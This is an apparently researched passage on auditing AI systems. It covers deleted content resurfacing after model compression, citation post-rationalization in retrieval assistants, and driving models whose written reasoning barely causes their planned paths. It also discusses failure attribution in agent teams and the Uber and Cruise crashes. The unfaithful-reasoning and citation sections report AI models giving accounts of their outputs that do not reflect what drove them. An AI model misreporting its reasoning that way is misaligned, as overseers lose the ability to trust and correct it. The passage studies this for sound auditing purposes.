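Deletion from a model's weights, called unlearning, is harder to verify than correction. Researchers usually test it by asking the model for the deleted material. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) examined seven unlearning methods on a model with eight billion parameters. Models that had passed a deletion audit at the usual 16-bit precision produced the deleted content again after compression to 4 bits per weight, which companies use to save memory. Compression to 8 bits did not bring the content back. An audit of the 16-bit model therefore doesn't show whether a compressed version will reveal deleted content to customers.

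Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that kept the score for word-for-word recall of deleted books below 1 after 4-bit compression, although the score for deleted news articles rose by 4.69 points to 5.79. Changing how the model selects its output words can also recover deleted material. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), this recovered far more private information than compression did, though it recovered nothing with some settings of the unlearning method.

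Unlearning also has side effects. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *RippleBench* that all eight methods they tested reduced accuracy on subjects related to the deleted topic, especially the most closely related ones. For instance, removing virology may make a model worse at questions about allergies.

The document store has a clear advantage for tracing, correcting and deleting information, but it doesn't control everything the model can output. If the old £10 fee was on public web pages during training, the model can still produce it after the company deletes its own page. The log also records only what the program retrieved for the model, which isn't necessarily what the model used.

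### Changing the record to see whether the output follows

To find out whether a car's plan to slow down for a cyclist depended on its object list, an investigator would delete the cyclist from the list, leave the camera images unchanged and rerun the planner. If the new plan no longer includes slowing down, the original plan depended on the list.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict version of this test. Let o be the sensor input, z the readable intermediate output and a the action. For a system with one intermediate step, their condition comes to

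p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′),

where do(z = z′) means that the experimenter overwrites z with a different value z′. The sensor input o is missing from the right-hand side because it should make no further difference once the experimenter has set z. If she overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and the camera images should have no other route by which to restore the original plan.

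A textbook pipeline meets this condition by construction, since its planner receives only the object list. In many fused systems, the final stage receives both z and o, so the readable output may influence that stage strongly, weakly or not at all. The degree of influence can only be determined by experiment.

The experiment needs a control, because a network can react to any change in its input, even a meaningless one. It must also intervene rather than just check that the record agrees with the action, because both may follow from the same images. Foutter and colleagues show that strict faithfulness requires the observation, each step of reasoning and the action to agree, but that a system can pass every such check while computing its action in another way.

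### Citations

Many assistants that use retrieval put a citation after each sentence, but these citations may not record what the model relied on. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the sentence, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the sentence. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from its weights and then cite a page that contains the same fact, which they call post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting documents.

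Researchers tested for post-rationalization in a system that retrieves documents before answering. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, usually two to four words, and added it to the end of a document that gave no real support for the claim. When they asked again, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

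Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added the missing control, running the same documents without the planted phrase. The control showed that one version of the test, which counts citations anywhere in the answer, can be badly misleading, because a document already cited for another sentence will keep that citation with or without the phrase. The version that produced the 57% figure doesn't have this flaw.

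In Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, a much smaller model, planting a phrase in a relevant but uncited document moved the citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on questions about web documents. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still among the documents.

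The studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so the gap between 57% and 14% doesn't show that citations have improved. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The training didn't make the citations more faithful. On the first set of questions, the agents followed the planted phrase 12.8% to 14.7% of the time, about as often as the original model.

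The planting test can expose unfaithful citations, but it can't prove that the others are faithful. A citation may stay on the original page because that page matches the answer better, even if the model never needed it. The ombudsman could check the £10 fee more directly with a test that follows from Wallat and colleagues' definition. He could change the fee on the cited page to £99, leave everything else alone and ask again. If the bot still quotes £10 and cites the same page, the citation isn't faithful.

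### Concept scores and object displays

A concept-bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as "cyclist ahead" or "wet road", and then computes its output from those predictions alone, so it seems to meet the strict test by design.

However, the predictions are usually scores between 0 and 1, and a score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. If engineers train both stages together, training favors any code that reduces the final error. The network could learn to output 0.97 for a cyclist on a dry road and 0.98 for a cyclist on ice. An auditor would read both as "cyclist ahead", but the final stage would brake earlier for 0.98.

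Because of leakage, causal dependence isn't quite enough for an audit. Changing the cyclist score changes the braking, but the auditor still misreads the reason. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on and see how much the output changes. Rounding removes the extra decimals, but the network could still use odd combinations of concepts as a code (ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations). Rounding can also make the system less accurate if the list lacks a concept that the task needs. Training the two stages separately removes the pressure to create such a code, but the second stage can still exploit any extra information in the scores.

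An object display can fail in the opposite way, by having no effect on the action. For example, deleting the cyclist's box from PARA-Drive's side-branch display would not change the planned path.

Another kind of display highlights the parts of the image where the network's features are most active. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a way to train a network so that these areas are smaller and more distinct, and checks the result by correlating feature activity with the steering, throttle and brake signals. This is better than judging the pictures by eye, but it doesn't test whether changing the highlighted areas would change the network's output. The network could respond to a cyclist's shadow while the display highlights the cyclist, and the correlation would look much the same.

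### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is easy to store and anyone can read it, so it meets the first condition of auditability very well. How well it meets the second depends on the model and the task. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier tests found that language models relied heavily on the written steps for some tasks, while for others the steps were mostly a justification added afterwards.

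Training can make this worse. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured how often a model that reads images and text gave an answer inconsistent with its own reasoning. When training rewarded only correct answers, the rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. A reward that ranked groups of reasoning traces by quality reduced the inconsistency and improved accuracy.

Driving allows a more precise test because researchers can measure the text's effect in meters. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) concludes that the written reasoning of driving models is a by-product of planning and doesn't cause the plan. When the experimenters put false information into the text input of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the model described the scene correctly but then planned a path that followed the false information.

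The most detailed evidence concerns Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models for driving. An Alpamayo model writes one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", and a separate output stage then generates the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) argued that the stated decision should directly condition the path, and reported that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

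Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path really depends on the text. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's reasoning with an edited version and measured how far the planned path moved on average. As a control, they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. Separately, they checked whether the unedited path ended up on the side, left or right, that the model's text had stated. On a set of 349 recorded driving events, three of the models gave these results:

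| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Movement after reversing or changing the stated decision | Movement after deleting the text | Movement after blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |

Alpamayo's stated reasons affect its path, but only weakly. Changing the decision in the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did, so the planner hardly needs the reasoning, though wrong reasoning can disturb it. Alpamayo-1.5 has had reinforcement learning, unlike the version of the older R1 model in this test. It was more sensitive than R1 to the content of its text, but its path matched the stated direction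 no more often.

A match rate of 46% or 49% is no better than chance, though the measure may slightly understate how often the path follows the stated direction. It uses only the side on which the path ends, and on a bending road a car can steer right around a truck and still finish to the left of where it started. But if the stated direction had much influence, the "left" and "right" paths should end in noticeably different places. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints were 0.01 meters apart.

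AutoVLA, a model from another team, shows why agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that the path relied on the text. Its path usually goes where its text indicates, and on a second dataset the two matched even more often, in 187 of 202 cases. Yet changing the text's meaning affected the path less than removing the text or replacing it with filler. This is likely because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the text and the path.

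Other experiments on Alpamayo support the same conclusion with less data. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with several texts that called for incompatible maneuvers, and the path didn't change at all. They tried this on only one scene, so the small but real effect that Manalu and colleagues found across hundreds of events is the better estimate. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 samples of Alpamayo's reasoning from before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

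Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with a reward for reasoning that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the action. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than that of the leading method for aligning reasoning with action, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, artificially altered scenes. By their own argument, though, a high consistency score can't show that the action came from the reasoning.

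Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an investigator. Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images an object given as the reason in the model's text, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the object, but the new path didn't always match the maneuver the text described. The text is therefore fairly good evidence of whether the network detected the object, but much weaker evidence of why the car moved as it did.

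### What record-keeping law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. That list includes the period of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match. The article does not require a readable intermediate result, or a test of whether an output depended on one.

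These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. A train-booking bot would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway, but since August 2026 it has had to tell travelers that they are talking to a machine.

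Cars mostly come under vehicle-approval law instead. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency maneuver. Conventional crash recorders store measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a collision. These records help establish what the car did and whether a person or the software was in control, but they don't show which object the planner was responding to.

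An end-to-end system can therefore satisfy logging rules of this kind. NVIDIA's early steering network had no object list, but a recorder could have stored each camera image, each steering command and the software version. Complying with these rules is evidence that a record exists, but very little evidence that the record accurately shows what the output relied on.

A developer of an end-to-end system can go further than the law requires by keeping everything needed to rerun a decision: the exact inputs, weights, settings and random seed. An auditor can then rerun the decision with a cyclist erased from the images and see whether the car still brakes. This is a serious answer to the claim that fused systems can't be audited, because it tests causal dependence directly, without relying on an explanation generated by the network. But these records need far more storage than a list of objects,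 and the company has to give outsiders access to the model. The auditor also has to guess what to change. If the car braked for a reflection, erasing the cyclist, a van and a traffic light one by one would rule those out without identifying the reflection as the cause.

### When a modular log is the better evidence

A log from a modular pipeline is stronger evidence than a network's written reasoning when the next module receives only what the log contains. For example, separate software can log the chatbot's timetable query as it passes through, and the program processes "York" as the same place an auditor would take it to be. Written reasoning lacks these advantages because the network produces it, the final stage can usually bypass it, and its words may not have their ordinary meaning in the network's computation.

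The advantage disappears if the next stage also receives hidden vectors, as in UniAD. UniAD's list of tracked objects needs the same test as Alpamayo's sentence, and without that test, neither is good evidence of why the car braked.

Even an accurate log covers only what crossed the interface. If the cyclist is missing from the object list in a strict pipeline, the auditor can be sure that the planner had no information about him. But the list doesn't show why the perception network missed him. To find out, she has to rerun the network on the original images, as she would with an end-to-end system.

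## Failure localization: finding the part at fault

Suppose the booking chatbot buys two tickets for Saturday instead of Friday. Its developers have a complete log of what each module passed to the next, and they want to know which module to repair. They can't determine this from the log alone, because it doesn't show whether correcting a particular module would have prevented the mistake.

### Correcting one step at a time

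Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this idea an exact form for teams of agents, meaning language models that each have a role and take turns working on a shared task. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take the action at one step, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it alone and let the later steps adjust. If τ′ is the new run, the original step is decisive when

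Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one gets the blame.

In the Saturday booking, suppose the understanding module recorded the wrong day, and a checking module that compares the record with the traveler's message approved it. Correcting either step would have saved the booking, so both are decisive, and the understanding module gets the blame because it acted first. Now suppose there is no checking module, and the policy module ignores the £40 limit and picks a £58 ticket. Correcting only the day produces an overpriced ticket for Friday, and correcting only the choice of ticket produces an affordable one for Saturday. Neither step is decisive alone, so the definition identifies no culprit, although both modules made mistakes.

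Even that result depends on how one reads the definition. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would also fix the choice of ticket once the day was right. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let the run continue after the correction, so the policy module could still pick the £58 ticket.

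Blaming the earliest step is also a convention, and other researchers use different ones. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching, because the run was still recoverable until then. This suits a developer who added the checker because they expected the understanding module to make occasional mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Investigators who use different conventions can therefore agree on everything that happened and still blame different modules.

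### Repairing a pipeline by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of counterfactual to decide which part of a system was most worth improving. Their system captioned photographs using three separately trained parts. A visual detector listed words for what was in the image, with a confidence score for each. A language model turned those words into the 500 most likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose one.

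Crowdworkers found 57.8% of the system's captions for 1,000 images satisfactory. Nushi and colleagues then paid workers to simulate a better version of each part. The workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were clumsy or described implausible scenes, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining stages and had workers judge the new captions.

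| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve, but it was the reranker. The complete set of repairs cost $1,850. Without those repairs, the designers would have had to build better components to find this out.

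The figures measure how much each repair would help if the other parts stayed the same, not how good each part is. Repairing the language model achieved little because most captions with language mistakes had other problems too. Repairing the reranker could help only when at least one of its ten candidates was satisfactory, which was true for 80.8% of the images. A better detector or language model would raise that percentage.

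Nushi and colleagues call this dependence "entanglement". In one example, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three parts contributed to the error, and the log doesn't show how much each one contributed.

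Repairing one part can make the result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer" among its words. After workers cut the list down to the prominent words, the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

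The same problem may also appear in the totals. Correcting only the objects in the word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%. Differences of about one point could be chance, but the individual captions show how the problem can arise. Even with the right activity in its list, the language model could produce phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

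Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe such dependence as "changing anything changes everything". Even in a single model, if one input starts to behave differently, retraining can change the weights of all the others. They warn of a similar effect when engineers train one model to correct another's mistakes, because improving the original model can then harm the whole system. The captioning system had clear boundaries and separately trained parts, but a good repair to one part could still make the overall results worse.

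Those boundaries made it possible to discover this before building anything, because workers could correct a list of words but not a hidden vector. In the driving network UniAD, correcting the list of tracked objects would reveal little about the tracker, because the plan hardly depends on that list.

### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Failures in teams of language-model agents can be hard to localize, even though the agents communicate in readable text. Zhang and colleagues studied this with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

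Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step at fault from the log. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it saw the whole log at once. It named the right step most often, 14.2% of the time, when it saw the log one step at a time. Guessing would be right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step, averaged in the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times, so a prediction can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell almost to zero.

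Totals over many failures were more dependable. In the one hand-built system, all three methods tested attributed the most decisive errors to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. A developer can use that to choose what to improve next, but not to explain to a particular customer why her booking went wrong.

Failure localization became considerably more accurate in 2026. Liao and colleagues start from the wrong final answer and trace backward through the steps that supplied its information, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. They also look for loops in which agents repeat an unsuccessful approach. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. The method still used GPT-4o and did worse with three newer open-weight models, so the gains came from the procedure. Liao and colleagues didn't test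 the strongest models of late 2026.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network specifically to locate faults and tested it on a different set of failures. It found the faulty step 63.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, this prevents developers from reliably identifying the cause of the failure. They collected 220 new failures with full records, including every agent's inputs, instructions and tool results, along with software for restarting the runs.

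| Failures tested | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' set | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
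| Chen and colleagues' set | Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' set | Full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' set | Specially trained network | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Chen and colleagues' scores can't be compared with Liao and colleagues' because the two groups used different sets, and only Chen and colleagues gave their methods the correct answer to each task. Within Chen and colleagues' set, full records nearly doubled the accuracy of identifying the faulty step, while the ability to rerun the system added only three points. A developer with a limited budget should probably start by storing what each part received.

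One of the three systems in that set was a single coding agent with tools, and the other two were teams of agents. With full records, the method found the right step in 29.6% of the single agent's failures and about 31% of the teams' failures. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't suggest that dividing a job among several agents makes the faulty step easier to find.

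Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Before they conferred, the experts who labeled Chen and colleagues' set had an agreement score of 0.64 on the step at fault, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure, since several explanations may be reasonable. Reruns can partly test a label. *TrajAudit* (2026) restarted coding agents from the corrected step and notes that this supports the claim that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but doesn't prove that it was the only cause.

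A newer collection, Who&When Pro, does not rely on expert opinion. Its makers planted an error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Removing the planted error restores success, so each failure has at least one answer known to be correct. But this method excludes cases like the booking with both the wrong day and the wrong price, where no single correction is enough. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some failures in the collection still have several acceptable answers.

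*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording blame as unresolved when the evidence can't distinguish between plausible causes. It also warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame, and the same is true of modules in a car.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a modular pipeline, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses the car's log to show what the software recorded about her.

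| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
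| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the perception software changed the woman's label, the prediction software stopped using her earlier positions and relied on the new label. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary because such objects had no goal, and it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The car had detected the woman moving toward its path for more than four seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as if she had just appeared. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

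The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies. According to the NTSB's final report, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving.

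The software reported no sensor or system failure, and each module handled its input as its designers had specified. The fault therefore lies in both the unstable, sometimes incorrect labels and the prediction software's rule of discarding her earlier positions when the label changed. Either would have done less harm without the other. This is another case of entanglement, and testing either module alone might not reveal it.

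Uber later ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version would have identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is close to the counterfactual test that the definition requires. But the new version kept an object's earlier positions, no longer delayed emergency braking and included other changes, so the result doesn't show which change was needed. The result also comes from the company whose car was at fault.

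Uber could have found the rule at fault by restoring the old rules one at a time and rerunning the data. The log had already narrowed the search to a few rules. A recording of only camera images and brake commands would have shown that the car failed to brake, but not that it had detected the pedestrian.

### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

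Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California's utilities regulator that includes a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the car tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately around the time of impact, which contributed to its collision-detection software wrongly registering a side collision. The car's programmed response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the spot as a valid stopping place.

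Exponent also ruled out the car's classification of the pedestrian, which had been intermittent, as in Tempe, as a cause of the dragging, because the software responded to a collision with any non-vehicle in the same way as a collision with a pedestrian. Investigators can only exclude a part like this if they know what the next part does with its output.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the failure only to the collision-detection subsystem and states that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. If so, the subsystem's error was decisive. But Exponent's account suggests that a correct map would probably have kept the car stationary too. The earliest-step rule would assign the fault to the map, since its error existed before the car reached the junction. Exponent instead calls the collision judgment the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

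*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a broader account. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman argues that the problem lay in functional insufficiencies, meaning designs that work as specified but are inadequate for the situation. Map errors are inevitable, so the software has to tolerate them. The car had also recently tracked a pedestrian who had likely been hit, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least a remote assistant's approval before moving again.

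The part at fault changes again if the failure is the first impact instead of the dragging. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on an earlier opportunity to avoid the impact. Almost five seconds before it, the car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for the possibility that they might collide. Updating collision detection would not help prevent the first impact, because that subsystem acts only after an impact.

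### Looking inside one network

An investigator can also apply the counterfactual definition to an end-to-end network, but has to decide what counts as a part. Two candidates are the network's training examples and its internal patterns of activity.

Tesla could trace its rolling stops to human driving in the training data because that cause was easy to guess. Influence functions are a way to search for causes that nobody has guessed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the error on one test case would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular example z:

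influence(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the direction in which a case's error rises fastest as the weights change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. A training example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that strongly changes the error on the test case.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximate version of influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that typical outputs didn't depend on only a handful of training passages. If thousands of examples each contributed a little to a car's late braking, there may be no small set whose removal would fix it. Retraining the network without the suspected examples would be the conclusive test, but this takes a great deal of computation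 for a large model.

Researchers can test internal activity more easily by changing it during a run, as ROME does to find where a network stores a fact. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the results of this test were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, so a layer can carry the wrong fact and still be a poor place to correct it.

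Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got closer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The experiment identified an intermediate step and showed that the answer depended on it, even though the model has no interface at that point.

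"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method for tracing a model's computation gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The method traces the computation through a simpler stand-in for the model, which can differ from the original, so the researchers have to confirm each finding by intervening in the original model.

A similar experiment on a driving network could at least separate two explanations for why a car hit a cyclist. If features for the cyclist were active and strengthening them made the car brake, the network had detected him but given him too little weight. If no such features were active, detection probably failed, though the researchers might have missed the right features. Either result would help the developers choose new training examples. They would then have to retrain the network and repeat their earlier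 tests, because retraining can change how it responds in other situations.

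## Inferring the safety of the whole from tests of its parts

A company has two ways to support a claim that its driverless car rarely kills anyone. It can drive the complete car until the record is long enough, or test the parts separately and calculate how often the whole will fail. The calculation is perhaps the best safety argument for modular design, because it may let engineers estimate how often failures too rare to observe will happen. But it requires engineers to know how often the parts fail together, which is much harder to establish than how often each one fails.

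### The cost of testing the whole

Suppose a system should fail with probability at most ε on each trial, and a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 2ε. A system with the higher rate fails on average once in 1/(2ε) trials, so after far fewer trials than that, neither it nor a system that meets the target will probably have failed. A whole-system test therefore needs on the order of 1/ε trials, whatever is inside the system.

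Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked this out for American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car completes any given mile without a death with probability R, it completes n such miles with probability Rⁿ. For a confidence level C that its death rate is no worse than the human one, it must drive

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

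miles without a death. At 95% confidence this is 275 million miles, or roughly 3/ε. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Fatal crashes are somewhat rarer than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 300 million miles.

Even a perfect record over that distance would only put an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of similar size, 5 billion miles from Volvo to show a 50% improvement on human drivers and 30 billion from Mobileye to show a 99.9% improvement. However, it argues that the statistics behind these estimates are inaccurate for small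 numbers of crashes.

Commercial fleets have shortened the time such a test takes. Driving nonstop at the speed RAND assumed, the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would cover 275 million miles in just over three months. But a fleet that size already exposes the public to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. Each software update also changes the system. Miles driven before Waymo's August 2025 prediction update, for example, were poor evidence of how the updated cars would behave around school buses.

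### The product argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that a modular system can avoid this burden. (They also argue that it can need far fewer training examples, which is a separate matter.) Take one kind of failure, such as hitting another vehicle. Their argument has two premises:

1. The failure happens only if several events z₁, …, z_T happen at once. For example, the camera software misses the vehicle, the radar software misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position.
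2. Each event is c-approximately independent of the earlier ones, meaning that P[z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}] ≤ c P[z_t]. If c is 1.1, the earlier events make the next one at most 10% more likely.

It follows that

P[failure] ≤ cᵀ × P[z₁] × … × P[z_T].

In the paper's example, three components each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ and c is 1.1, so the bound on the probability of a joint failure is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million error-free examples would be enough to establish all three component rates with 95% confidence. Observing a single joint failure would take roughly 10¹⁸ examples.

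The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the second premise. The component tests would look the same in every row of this table:

| How three components with failure rates of 10⁻⁶ behave | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Nearly independent (c = 1.1) | At most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Clearly correlated (c = 1,000) | At most 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables all three | At least 10⁻⁸ |
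| They always fail together | 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the other two components always fail when the first does, so adding them achieves nothing. In the row above it, 99% of each component's failures are independent, but the true probability is still more than seven billion times the figure in the paper's example.

### Parts in a row and parts in parallel

The first premise describes redundancy, not modularity. In the textbook pipeline, perception, prediction and planning run in sequence, and an error in any one of them can cause a crash. Their failure probabilities add up, so three stages at 10⁻⁶ each give a total of up to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Failure probabilities multiply only where two or more components do the same job in parallel and any one of them can prevent a crash, as with a camera detector and a radar detector.

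Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's conclusion that an end-to-end system can't have such a bound is true of a single network. But a company could run several end-to-end networks on different sensors, with a simple device that stops the car when they disagree, and apply the same algebra under the same assumptions. Clear boundaries between modules do make redundancy easier to add, because engineers can duplicate only the detector instead of the whole driving system.

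### Are dangerous vehicles easier to detect?

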